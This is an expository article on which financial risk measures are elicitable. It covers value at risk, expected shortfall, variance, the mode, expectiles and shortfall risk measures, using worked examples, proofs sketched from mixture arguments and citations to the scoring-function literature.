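# Elicitable risk measures and scoring functions: which tail-risk measures can be estimated by minimising a loss

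## What does it mean to estimate a risk measure by minimising a loss?

A risk measure assigns one number to the probability distribution of a future loss. Banks, insurers and investment funds use such numbers to express risk as an amount of capital that serves as a buffer against future losses. The best-known examples are value at risk and expected shortfall, which both describe the distribution's tail of large losses. Variance, an older choice, describes the distribution's spread.

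Risk measures have to be estimated from observed losses because the loss distribution itself is unknown. One very general method is to assign a penalty to every pair of forecast and outcome, then find the forecast with the smallest average penalty. Least squares estimates a mean this way. Statisticians call a risk measure elicitable if some penalty makes this method work for it. Value at risk is elicitable. Expected shortfall and variance are not elicitable on their own, although both often appear in minimisation problems.

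### A loss with three outcomes

Authors use different conventions for signs and levels. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, notes that risk management has no settled convention on whether losses are positive or negative. Here, losses are positive and the level α is close to 1. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, counts profits as positive and puts extreme losses at levels near 0, so a level of 5 per cent in that paper corresponds to 95 per cent here.

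In this example, the loss Y is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.06 and 50 with probability 0.04, and α = 0.95. The mean of Y is 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6.

Value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the loss, the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. The loss is at most 0 with probability 0.90, which is too low, and at most 10 with probability 0.96, which is high enough, so the VaR is 10. It would still be 10 if the worst loss were 5,000 instead of 50, and this insensitivity to the size of the worst losses is one of the standard criticisms of VaR.

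Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the worst 1 − α share of losses, so it depends on how bad the tail is. The worst 5 per cent here consists of the 0.04 of probability at 50 and another 0.01 at 10, which gives (0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 42. A common shorthand describes ES as the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR, but here that gives 26, because it includes all 0.06 of the probability at 10. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give a correction for distributions with a jump at the quantile, which here yields 26 + (26 − 10) × (0.10/0.05 − 1) = 42. For continuous distributions the correction is zero and the shorthand is accurate. ES is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile.

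Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 99.24, of which the outcome of 50 alone contributes 89.87. Variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, which is a drawback in a risk measure.

Much of the argument over which measure to use has been about coherence, a set of four requirements from Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath in 1999. A coherent measure is monotone (if one loss is never smaller than another, its risk is not smaller either), shifts one for one when cash is added or removed, scales with the size of the position, and never penalises diversification, meaning that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. VaR fails the last requirement. For example, two independent copies of Y each have a VaR of 10, but their sum is at most 20 with probability 0.9216 and at most 50 with probability 0.9936, so the VaR of the sum is 50, which is more than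 10 + 10. The ES of the sum is 52.56, which is less than 42 + 42. ES is coherent in general. Variance is not because, for one thing, doubling a position quadruples it.

### Scores and the numbers they pick out

A scoring function, or score, is a function S(x, y) that gives the penalty for forecasting x when y happens. Average it over the distribution of Y and the result is the expected score, a curve in the forecast x. With squared error, S(x, y) = (x − y)², the curve for the example is

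0.90x² + 0.06(x − 10)² + 0.04(x − 50)² = x² − 5.2x + 106 = (x − 2.6)² + 99.24.

The expected squared error is lowest only at x = 2.6, the mean. For any distribution with a finite variance, it equals (x − mean)² plus the variance, so the mean is the only minimiser.

A score is strictly consistent for a risk measure, relative to a class of distributions, if for every distribution in the class the expected score is smallest at the true value of the measure and nowhere else. A risk measure is elicitable relative to the class if it has such a score. Both definitions appear in this form in Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the paper that most later work on risk measures starts from. (For quantiles "the true value" can be a whole interval, which happens when the distribution function is flat at exactly α. In the example it is not.)

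Whether a risk measure is elicitable depends on the class of distributions considered. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with a finite second moment. Without that restriction, a distribution can have a finite mean but an infinite expected squared error at every x, so minimising the expected error cannot identify the mean. Shrinking the class makes elicitation easier, sometimes trivial. If a loss Y is normal with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, its ES at level 0.95 is about 2.06σ. Squared error elicits σ², which is the mean of Y², and ES is a one-to-one function of σ², so ES is elicitable relative to this class. The negative results about ES concern classes large enough for the shape of the tail to vary.

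An identification function is a function V(x, y) whose expected value is zero exactly when x is the true value. For the mean, V(x, y) = x − y works. This is half the slope of squared error in x, so minimising expected squared error is the same problem as finding where the expected value of V is zero. For the α-quantile, the usual choice is 1 − α when y ≤ x and −α when y > x. In the running example, the expected value of this function is never exactly zero. It is −0.05 for forecasts from 0 up to 10, and +0.01 at 10. The sign change still marks the VaR, but the definition strictly requires a distribution with no jump there.

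### What a consistent score is good for

A risk measure that is not elicitable can still be estimated. For example, given a thousand losses from one fixed distribution, averaging the worst fifty gives a reasonable estimate of ES. Estimation is harder when the distribution changes over time. Davis points out that in a trading book, the distribution of tomorrow's loss given today's information changes each day, and each day produces only one loss, so there is no sample from any single distribution whose tail one could average.

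Minimising an average score avoids this problem. An analyst can write the forecast for day t as a function of the previous day's market conditions, with unknown parameters, and choose the parameters that minimise the average of S(forecast, loss) over all past days. If the score is strictly consistent, the expected penalty on each day is lowest at that day's true value, so a model able to produce all the true values has the lowest expected average. Ordinary regression does this for means, and quantile regression does it for VaR. Ziegel points out that there is no direct analogue for ES because ES lacks a strictly consistent score.

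Ranking rival forecasters works by the same arithmetic: give each one an average score over the same days and prefer the lowest. How badly this goes with a mismatched score is clear from a simulation in Gneiting's paper. The quantity to forecast is a volatile asset value whose conditional mean changes daily. A "statistician" knows the process and always reports the true conditional mean. An "optimist" always says 5 and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. After 100,000 forecasts the average scores are these:

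| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. Only squared error ranks the statistician, who knows the process, first. Someone who forecasts 0.05 every day beats the statistician under absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist does so under relative error. Absolute error is a valid score for forecasts of the median, which in this set-up is 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who reports that median lowers the absolute error to 0.86, whereas the statistician reported the mean.

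Such mismatches also arise outside simulations. Gneiting cites a US Census Bureau plan to grade population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different estimates minimise these two criteria, so no single estimate could be best on both.

The choice of score also affects what forecasters have reason to report. A forecaster who will pay the penalty S(x, Y) minimises the expected payment by reporting the number that the score elicits from the distribution they believe Y has. If the client wants the mean but sets the penalty by absolute error, the forecaster may expect to pay more for reporting the mean than for reporting the median. With a score that is strictly consistent for the measure the client wants, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, add that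 the client should choose the score before seeing the data and tell the forecasters which one it is; otherwise the client can choose a score afterwards that makes a particular forecaster win. All of this assumes that forecasters minimise the expected penalty. One who dislikes variable pay, or who only cares about finishing first, may still have reasons to misreport.

### From Savage to Gneiting

Much of the theory comes from this incentive problem. In 1971 Leonard Savage characterised the scores that make the mean the best report. Under mild smoothness conditions they are the functions φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) with φ convex, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error. In a 1985 Berkeley doctoral thesis on incentives for better cost forecasts, Kent Osband studied which features of a distribution have a score that makes them the best report, and found a condition that all such features must satisfy.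 The thesis stayed unpublished, but *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) shows the kind of problem behind it. A planner asks an agent of unknown expertise for the mean of an uncertain outcome and cannot verify how much effort the agent spends on the forecast. The planner has to design a payment that induces both a sensible amount of effort and truthfulness, and a strictly consistent score achieves the second.

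The word "consistent" came from meteorology, where Murphy and Daan used it in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined "elicitable" in 2008 at a conference on electronic commerce. Gneiting combined this work and applied it to finance in a paper that circulated from 2009 and appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2011. He found that VaR is elicitable but that ES, which he called CVaR, is not, relative to any class that contains all distributions with finitely many outcomes. He concluded that "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts". This mattered to regulators because by 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, was considering a switch from VaR to ES.

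### The minimiser and the minimum

That result is puzzling because people have computed ES by minimising an expected loss since Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for it in 2000. The explanation is that a minimisation problem produces two numbers, the point where the curve is lowest and the height of the curve there.

In the running example, expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is 2.6, the mean, and its value there is 99.24, the variance. Minimising squared error therefore lets us calculate the variance, but squared error is unsuitable for scoring a forecaster whose job is to report the variance. A forecast of 99.24 has an expected penalty of about 9,439, compared with 99.24 for a forecast of 2.6.

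VaR and ES are related in a similar way. The standard score for quantiles is 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast x, and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below. Its expected value is lowest at x = 10, the VaR, where it equals 1.97. Dividing 1.97 by 0.05 and adding the mean loss of 2.6 gives the ES, 42.

Elicitability concerns only where an expected loss reaches its minimum, not the minimum value. A risk measure may be the minimiser of one expected loss, the minimum value of another, both, or neither, and a test on mixtures helps to tell which. Suppose a biased coin decides which of two distributions the financial loss will come from. A forecaster who cannot see the coin must use the same x in both cases, so on average they can do no better than one who can see it. Any minimum value must therefore be at least as large for the mixture as the weighted average of its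 values for the two parts. VaR can violate this condition. If a sure loss of 0 has weight 0.96 and a sure loss of 100 has weight 0.04, the 95% VaR of the mixture is 0, while the weighted average is 4. So VaR, which is a minimiser, cannot be a minimum value. Variance and ES are minimum values but, on any rich class of distributions, are not minimisers.

The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γY)] with γ > 0, is both the minimiser over v and the minimum value of the expected value of v + (exp(γ(Y − v)) − 1)/γ. With γ = 0.1, it equals 19.46 in the running example. The sum of the VaRs at levels 0.95 and 0.99 is neither a minimiser nor a minimum value. Gneiting mentions that sums of two distinct quantiles are generally not elicitable, and the coin argument shows that this sum cannot be a minimum value either. With weight 0.005 on a certain loss of 100 and the rest on a certain loss of 0, the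 sum is 0 for the mixture, which is below the weighted average of 1.

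## Why does this work for value at risk but not for expected shortfall or variance?

Value at risk has a strictly consistent score because it is a quantile, and a quantile minimises the expected penalty when the penalty is heavier for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high. A short algebraic proof, using losses with two or three outcomes, shows that expected shortfall and variance have no such score on any reasonably wide class of distributions.

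### The pinball score

Statisticians usually call the standard score for quantiles the pinball score. For a general level α, its formula is

S(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − α)(x − y),

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the loss y is at most the forecast x, and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.95, underestimating a loss costs nineteen times as much as overestimating it by the same amount.

Suppose a forecaster raises x by a small amount h, and let F(x) be the probability that the loss is at most x. With probability F(x) the forecast was already high enough, and the penalty grows by (1 − α)h. With probability 1 − F(x) it was too low, and the penalty shrinks by αh. The slope of the expected score is therefore

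(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

The curve falls while F(x) is below α and rises once F(x) is above it, so it is lowest at the α-quantile. Where F jumps, the curve has a kink, and the formula gives the slope just to the right of it. In the running example F is 0.90 between 0 and 10 and 0.96 between 10 and 50. The slope is −0.05 on the first stretch and +0.01 on the second, with the minimum at the VaR of 10:

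| Forecast x | Expected penalty for being too high | Expected penalty for being too low | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| 30 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |

The curve is very shallow to the right of the minimum. Reporting 11 instead of 10 raises the average score by only 0.01, so it may take a great many losses to tell the two forecasts apart.

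The quantile is not unique if F is flat at exactly α. If the three probabilities in the example were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, F would equal 0.95 from 10 to 50. The expected score would then have zero slope and equal 2.35 throughout that range. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) defines the quantile as the whole closed interval, so any forecast inside it counts as correct. One can also restrict the class to distributions with a unique quantile.

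Defining VaR as the lower end of the interval does not help, because no score is strictly consistent for that choice. Take a loss of 10 with probability p and 50 otherwise. For p slightly below 0.95 the VaR is 50, so a strictly consistent score would need a lower expected value at 50 than at 10. Expected scores are linear in p, so at p = 0.95 the forecast of 50 must still be at least as good as the forecast of 10, even though the lower end of the interval is now 10.

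Other scores also elicit quantiles. Gneiting gives their general form, under mild conditions, as (1{y ≤ x} − α)(g(x) − g(y)) with g increasing. If g is smooth, the slope of the expected score becomes g′(x)(F(x) − α), which still changes sign at the α-quantile. The pinball score needs a loss with a finite mean, whereas a bounded g works even when the mean is infinite. But the pinball score is convex in the forecast, which makes it much easier to minimise numerically. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) proved in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that, for losses in a bounded interval, it is essentially the only convex quantile score.

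### Best forecasts and mixtures

Consider again the coin that decides which of two distributions the loss will come from. Suppose that a risk measure has the same value t under both distributions, and that S is a strictly consistent score for it. If the coin selects the second distribution with probability p, the expected score under the mixture is

E[S(x, Y)] = (1 − p) E₀[S(x, Y)] + p E₁[S(x, Y)],

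where E₀ and E₁ are expectations under the two parts. Both terms on the right are smallest at x = t and nowhere else, so their sum is too. The value of the risk measure for the mixture must therefore be t as well.

Osband found that every elicitable measure has convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions have the same value of the measure, so does every mixture of them in the class. If a coin toss decides which of the two distributions applies, a forecaster who would report t for either one should also report t before seeing the toss. The proof assumes nothing about the score's shape, not even continuity, so a single violation rules out every possible score.

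VaR satisfies the condition. If t is the unique α-quantile of two distributions, both distribution functions are below α to the left of t and above α to the right of it. The same is true of any weighted average of the two functions, so t is also the unique α-quantile of the mixture.

For ES at level 0.95, compare a certain loss of 1 with a loss of 2 that occurs with probability 0.025 and is otherwise 0. The certain loss has an ES of 1. The worst 5 per cent of the risky loss consists of 0.025 of probability at 2 and 0.025 at 0, so its ES is also 1. An equal mixture of the two is 2 with probability 0.0125, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.4875. Its worst 5 per cent consists of 0.0125 at 2 and 0.0375 at 1, which gives

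(0.0125 × 2 + 0.0375 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.25.

If ES had a strictly consistent score, 1 would be the best forecast for each part and therefore for the mixture, but the ES of the mixture is 1.25. It is higher because ES averages the worst 5 per cent of the pooled outcomes. When the risky loss is taken alone, half of its worst 5 per cent are zeros. In the mixture, outcomes of 1 from the other distribution replace those zeros.

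Gneiting's own counterexample mixes two non-constant losses. In one version, the first loss is 0 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 10 or 50 with equal chances, and the second is 20 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 30. Both have an ES of 30, but their equal mixture has an ES of 32.5. Gneiting adds that continuous distributions concentrated near these points behave in the same way, so the failure does not depend on the jumps in the example. Ziegel credits Weber with noticing in 2006 that the level sets of ES are not convex, and shows that the same failure occurs for all spectral risk measures (weighted averages of ES at different levels) except the mean.

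Variance fails even more simply. Certain losses of 0 and 1 both have variance 0, while an equal mixture of them is a fair coin flip with variance 0.25. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, works out the general formula. If two distributions have variance s and means m₀ and m₁, a mixture with weight p on the second has variance

s + p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁)².

Mixing therefore leaves the variance unchanged only if the means agree. ES depends on VaR in a similar way. Among distributions with the same VaR, ES is the expected value of a fixed function of the loss, so mixing two with equal ES leaves it unchanged. In the first counterexample the VaRs are 1 and 0, so mixing can change ES. This suggests asking forecasters for the mean along with the variance, or VaR along with ES. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) showed that VaR and ES have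 a strictly consistent score when reported as a pair.

A measure that fails the test can still be easy to estimate. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, use the square of the mean as an example. A loss that is always −1 and a loss that is always 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but their equal mixture has a squared mean of 0, so no score elicits it. But we can estimate the mean by least squares and square the result. Variance needs two means, those of Y and Y².

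### When convex level sets are enough

Gneiting left open whether the converse holds, that is, whether every measure with convex level sets is elicitable. Steinwart and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns distributions with bounded densities relative to some fixed finite measure (for losses between 0 and 100, this can simply be length along the interval). The risk measure T has to satisfy two conditions:

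- **Continuity.** T changes only slightly if the probabilities of all events change only slightly. The precise requirement is continuity in total variation distance.
- **No flat spots.** Whenever T has a value t in the interior of its range, arbitrarily small changes to the density can push it above t, and others can push it below.

Under these conditions, a risk measure is elicitable if and only if it has convex level sets. Both properties are also equivalent to having a bounded identification function, and to having a score whose expected value rises as the forecast moves away from the truth in either direction.

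The main idea of the proof is geometric. Fix a value t and think of each distribution as a point in a large space. Continuity and convex level sets together imply that the distributions with T below t form a convex set, and that those with T above t form another. A hyperplane can separate the two sets. In this space a hyperplane amounts to a function V(t, y) whose expected value is zero for the distributions on it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This is an identification function at t. Doing the same for every t and adding up the results gives a score:

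S(x, y) = ∫ V(r, y) dr, with r running from a fixed starting point to x.

Integrating V(r, y) over r up to the forecast x gives a score whose expected value has slope E[V(x, Y)] at x. This slope is negative below the true value and positive above it. For the α-quantile, V(r, y) is 1{y ≤ r} − α, and the integral is the pinball score plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

The difficult step is integrating the separating functions over t, because the functions for different values of t have to fit together well enough for the integral to be defined. Steinwart and colleagues found that an earlier proof by Nicolas Lambert failed at this step because it relied on a convergence argument that works in finitely many dimensions but not in infinitely many, so they used a different argument. Their proof shows that a score exists but doesn't give a formula for it, so one has to find the formula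 separately for each measure.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With unbounded losses, even the mean violates the continuity condition, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can move it a long way, yet squared error elicits the mean whenever the variance is finite. The theorem also applies only to measures that consist of one number. For measures that consist of several numbers, Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that convex level sets are not enough in general. When losses are confined to a bounded range, ES and variance both satisfy the continuity condition but do not have convex level sets.

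### The mode

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value or, for a continuous distribution, the point where the density is highest. The mode has convex level sets, because if two densities both peak at t, so does any weighted average of them. It is elicitable for some kinds of distribution but not others.

For discrete distributions with a unique mode, a score of 0 for an exact hit and 1 for a miss elicits the mode. The expected score is the probability of a miss, which in the running example is 0.10 for a forecast of 0, 0.94 for 10 and 0.96 for 50. With a continuous distribution, every exact forecast misses with probability 1, so all forecasts have the same expected score. Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether some other score would work. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that none does if the class of distributions contains all densities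 with a unique highest point.

The proof relies on peaks that are very high but contain hardly any probability. For example, a loss distribution could have 0.999 of its probability spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the density is 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 in a triangular peak at 50 with a base of 0.0002 and a height of 10. The mode is 50, but a sample of a thousand losses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none from the peak. An expected score weights outcomes by their probability, so such a peak barely affects it, however high the peak is.

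Densities like this may hardly ever occur in practice, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, accept that the practical relevance of the original result is questionable. They prove that the mode is still not elicitable among continuous densities with only one local maximum. Such a density cannot have its mode in a remote spike, so they needed another argument. For any two points a and b inside an interval, there is a sequence of single-peaked densities that converges to the uniform distribution on the interval, with each density peaking slightly at a. Another sequence converges to the same distribution with peaks at b. Under a strictly consistent score, a must have the better expected score for the first sequence and b for the second, so in the limit the two forecasts must have equal expected scores. Since this holds for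 every interval that contains a and b, they can show, with some further steps, that the score hardly depends on the forecast at all, which contradicts strict consistency.

The lower end of a quantile interval has the same problem, because it too jumps while expected scores change gradually. The continuity condition of Steinwart and colleagues excludes such jumps. In a related example closer to risk management, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) found that the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probabilities of ever larger losses decline, is not elicitable either. A mixture that gives even a billionth of its weight to the heavier-tailed of two distributions has the index of the heavier tail, but so small a weight barely changes any expected score. ES is less extreme in this respect because it depends on a fixed share of the probability.

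For ES and variance, asking for a second number solves the problem. For the mode, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no finite list of numbers is enough, provided each list has an identification function. The midpoint of the interval of a given width that captures the most probability does have a score, which is 1 if the loss is more than ε away from the forecast and 0 otherwise. This midpoint approaches the mode as ε shrinks, and Heinrich tested it as a substitute on a mixture of normal distributions with two peaks of different heights. At six settings of ε from 0.5 down to 0.001, the estimate was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, and results got worse once ε fell below 0.1.

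Dearborn and Frongillo point out that for small ε the true midpoint lies very close to the higher peak, so the simulation also shows how badly one can estimate the midpoint, even though it is elicitable. Elicitability is a property of exact expected scores. How much data an average score needs to come close to its expected value is a separate issue, and it can be a serious problem for tail measures because they depend on rare events.

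### Narrow and wide classes of distributions

Shrinking the class can only make elicitation easier, so a measure that is not elicitable on some class is not elicitable on any larger one. A counterexample with a few simple losses therefore proves that the measure is not elicitable on any class that contains those losses and their mixture. Brehmer notes that "not elicitable" without qualification is shorthand for "not elicitable on any reasonably rich class", and that what counts as rich is a matter of judgement.

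Several of the measures above become elicitable if the class of distributions is narrow enough. Among losses with mean zero, variance is the mean of Y², so the score (x − y²)² elicits it. The squared mean is elicitable among losses that are never negative and have a finite variance, because it determines the mean for such losses. Among symmetric densities with a single peak and a finite variance, the mode equals the mean, so squared error elicits both.

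Narrowing the class of distributions does not always make a measure elicitable. Variance is not elicitable even on the class of all normal distributions, unless the mean is known. The argument with a coin does not apply directly here, because an equal mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal. But suppose a mean m is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, and the loss is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. If variance had a strictly consistent score on this class, 1 would be the best forecast for every m, and therefore also for someone who does not know m. But for that person the loss is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, so the best forecast would have to be 4, which is a contradiction.

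Relying on a narrow class is risky if the true distribution may lie outside it. In the running example, the mean of Y² is 106. The method that elicits ES among normal losses with mean zero therefore gives about 2.06 × √106, or 21, which is half the correct value of 42. More data would not correct the error, because the expected score is lowest at the wrong value.

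## Which single-number risk measures are elicitable?

Few of the risk measures that satisfy the usual axioms are elicitable on wide classes of distributions, and which ones are depends on the axioms imposed. All the measures in the table depend only on the distribution of the loss and are monotone, and adding a fixed amount of cash changes each of them by that amount.

| Family | Further requirement | Elicitable members |
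|---|---|---|
| Distortion measures | risks add up when losses rise and fall together | quantiles and the mean |
| Spectral measures | the same, and no penalty for diversification | the mean |
| Coherent measures | risk scales with the position, and no penalty for diversification | expectiles with a weight of at least one half |
| Convex measures | the average of two positions is at most as risky as the two are on average | shortfall risk measures with a convex loss function |

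### Distortion measures

A distortion risk measure changes the probability of exceeding each loss level and then computes a mean. For a loss that is never negative,

ρ(Y) = ∫ h(P(Y > y)) dy, with y running from 0 to infinity,

where h is a non-decreasing function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. In the running example the probability of exceeding y is 0.10 up to 10 and 0.04 from there to 50, so ρ(Y) = 10h(0.10) + 40h(0.04). With h(p) = p this is the mean, 2.6. For VaR, h jumps from 0 to 1 just above p = 0.05, which gives 10. For ES, h climbs in a straight line and reaches 1 at p = 0.05, which gives 10 + 40 × 0.8 = 42.

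Comonotonic additivity distinguishes distortion measures from other risk measures. Two losses are comonotonic if both are increasing functions of one common factor, so neither can hedge the other. Under a distortion measure, the risk of their sum equals the total of their individual risks.

Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, give a short proof that only quantiles and the mean survive. Take a loss that is y with probability λ and x otherwise. Its risk is x + h(λ)(y − x). Choose x below 1 and y above 1 so that this equals 1, which is also the risk of a certain loss of 1. Convex level sets then require a risk of 1 for any mixture with weight p on the uncertain loss and 1 − p on the certain one. Writing this out and eliminating x and y leaves a condition on h alone:

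h(λ) = h(λ)h(1 − (1 − λ)p) + (1 − h(λ))h(λp), for all λ and p.

ES violates this condition. With λ = 0.025 and p = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.625, which is the earlier counterexample in another form. If h is zero on an initial interval, or reaches 1 before λ = 1, then under the condition it can only jump once from 0 to 1, and the measure is a quantile. Otherwise h must be smooth, and differentiating the condition with respect to p at p = 1 gives h′(λ)(λ − h(λ)) = 0. So h(λ) = λ wherever h is rising, and the measure is the mean.

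The argument assumes that h rises somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. A constant h in that range also satisfies the condition, and the measure is then a fixed weighted average of the smallest and largest possible losses. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, cover this case in a longer proof and rule it out at the last step. Like the extreme value index, this measure can jump when a tiny probability changes, while expected scores hardly change. Kou and Peng also define elicitability slightly differently, requiring only that the measure be the smallest minimiser of the expected score, so the lower end of a quantile interval qualifies.

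Ziegel's result that the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure follows, because spectral measures are the distortion measures with a concave h, and a jump in the middle of the range is not concave. (A jump right at zero is concave and gives the largest possible loss, but tiny probabilities rule that out too.)

Wang and Ziegel trace the conflict between comonotonic additivity and elicitability to two kinds of averaging. Comonotonic additivity makes a risk measure linear when one averages outcomes quantile by quantile, while elicitability concerns averages of probabilities, which are mixtures of distributions. Only the mean is linear under both. Quantiles can still satisfy both properties because elicitability requires convex level sets, a condition that constrains only mixtures of distributions with the same value of the risk measure.

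### Median shortfall

Kou and Peng conclude that anyone who wants comonotonic additivity, elicitability and a focus on the tail should use median shortfall. This is the median of the worst 1 − α share of losses, whereas ES is their mean. If F(x) is the probability that the loss is at most x, the share of the tail at or below x is (F(x) − α)/(1 − α), which reaches one half when F(x) reaches (1 + α)/2. So the median shortfall at level 0.95 is the VaR at level 0.975. In the running example it is 50, because losses of 50 make up 80 per cent of the worst 5 per cent.

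Median shortfall therefore still has VaR's main weakness, which is that it ignores the size of losses beyond a quantile, although that quantile is further into the tail. If half of the 0.04 probability at 50 moves to 5,000, median shortfall stays at 50, while ES rises from 42 to 2,022.

Kou and Peng regard this stability as an advantage. They call median shortfall robust because a small error in the assumed distribution only slightly changes the behaviour of the estimate, provided the quantile function has no jump at that level. ES is not robust in this sense. Emmer and colleagues reply that very large values in finance and insurance are real events, not measurement errors. They prefer a notion of robustness based on average distances between outcomes, which ES also satisfies. Ignoring the 5,000, as median shortfall does, helps if it is a typing error, but leaves out the most important number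 in the data if it is a claim that an insurer will have to pay.

### Expectiles

Coherent measures need not be additive for comonotonic losses, and dropping that requirement makes room for one more family. The τ-expectile of Y, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, is the number e that solves the balance equation

τ E[(Y − e)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(e − Y)⁺],

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 the solution is the mean. With τ = 0.95 in the running example, e lies between 10 and 50, so the equation becomes

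0.95 × 0.04 × (50 − e) = 0.05 × (0.90e + 0.06(e − 10)),

and e = 1.93/0.086, or about 22.4.

In financial terms, e is an amount of capital. A firm that holds 22.4 against Y has 20.94 left over on average and an average uncovered loss of 1.10. The first is 19 times the second, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. Expectiles are elicitable because they minimise the expected value of an asymmetric squared error, with weight τ on losses above the forecast and 1 − τ on losses below it. Setting the slope of that expected value to zero gives the balance equation.

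Ziegel proved that expectiles with τ of at least one half are the only elicitable coherent risk measures, provided that the measure depends only on the distribution and that the class contains simple discrete losses. (In Ziegel's sign convention, τ is at most one half.) The proof starts with two-outcome losses, for which a coherent measure is a weighted average of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the probability p of the worse one. Elicitability requires convex level sets, and these force the measure to multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by a constant. For the 0.95-expectile the constant is 19. A loss of 40 with probability 0.04, and 0 otherwise, has odds of 1 to 24, which become 19 to 24, so its expectile is 40 × 19/43, or 17.7.

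To get from two outcomes to all bounded losses, Ziegel uses a theorem by Kusuoka, which represents every coherent measure of this kind as the largest of a set of weighted averages of ES at different levels. The result for two outcomes restricts this set so much that only the expectile remains. At τ = 0.95 it equals the maximum over all levels β of

w ES_β(Y) + (1 − w) E[Y], with w = 18(1 − β)/(18(1 − β) + 1).

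In the running example, the maximum is at β = 0.96, where ES is 50 and w is 0.4186, which gives 0.4186 × 50 + 0.5814 × 2.6 = 22.44. With a fixed β, this weighted average would be a spectral measure and so not elicitable. That result does not apply to expectiles because the maximising β changes with the distribution.

An expectile with τ below one half is still elicitable, but it rewards concentration instead of diversification.

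Emmer and colleagues understandably think that expectiles are less intuitive than VaR or ES. The weight τ is not a probability. For a normal loss, the 0.95-expectile is only about 1.14 standard deviations above the mean, and the loss exceeds it 13 per cent of the time. Expectiles also depend on the size of profits. If the outcome of 0 in the running example becomes a profit of 10, the expectile falls from 22.4 to 17.2, while VaR and ES stay at 10 and 42. An investor may want this, but a regulator concerned about insolvency may find it odd that larger ordinary profits reduce the capital requirement.

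Their more serious objection is that expectiles can miss concentrations of risk. Suppose an insurer splits Y into two layers, the first 10 of any loss and everything above 10. The layers are comonotonic, so holding both provides no hedge. Their 0.95-expectiles are 6.8 and 17.7, which add up to 24.5, but the expectile of Y is 22.4, so the insurer seems to get a diversification benefit of about 2. The ES values of the layers are 10 and 32, which add up to the ES of Y, 42.

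### Shortfall risk measures

Convex measures drop the scaling requirement. This can make sense for very large positions, which may be hard to sell, so that doubling one more than doubles its risk. The elicitable measures in this family are shortfall risk measures, which have little to do with expected shortfall despite the name. Föllmer and Schied introduced them in 2002 as

ρ(Y) = the smallest m with E[ℓ(Y − m)] ≤ 0,

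where ℓ is a non-decreasing function, negative for gains and positive for losses. So ρ(Y) is the smallest amount of capital that makes the remaining position acceptable on average, when ℓ says how much each gain or loss counts. The expectile has ℓ(z) = τz for losses and (1 − τ)z for gains. The entropic risk measure, with ℓ(z) = exp(γz) − 1, belongs here too. VaR also has this form, with ℓ equal to α for losses and −(1 − α) otherwise, but this ℓ is not convex and neither is VaR.

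Weber proved in 2006 that, under some extra conditions, a measure has this form if mixtures of acceptable distributions are always acceptable and mixtures of unacceptable ones never are. A linear function of the distribution then separates the two groups, much as in the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, and this function is the expected value of some function ℓ of the loss. If a position that loses z with probability p and gains 1 otherwise is only just acceptable, then pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−1) = 0, which determines ℓ(z) once ℓ(−1) is set. The same ℓ works at every level of capital because adding cash to a position changes the measure by the same amount.

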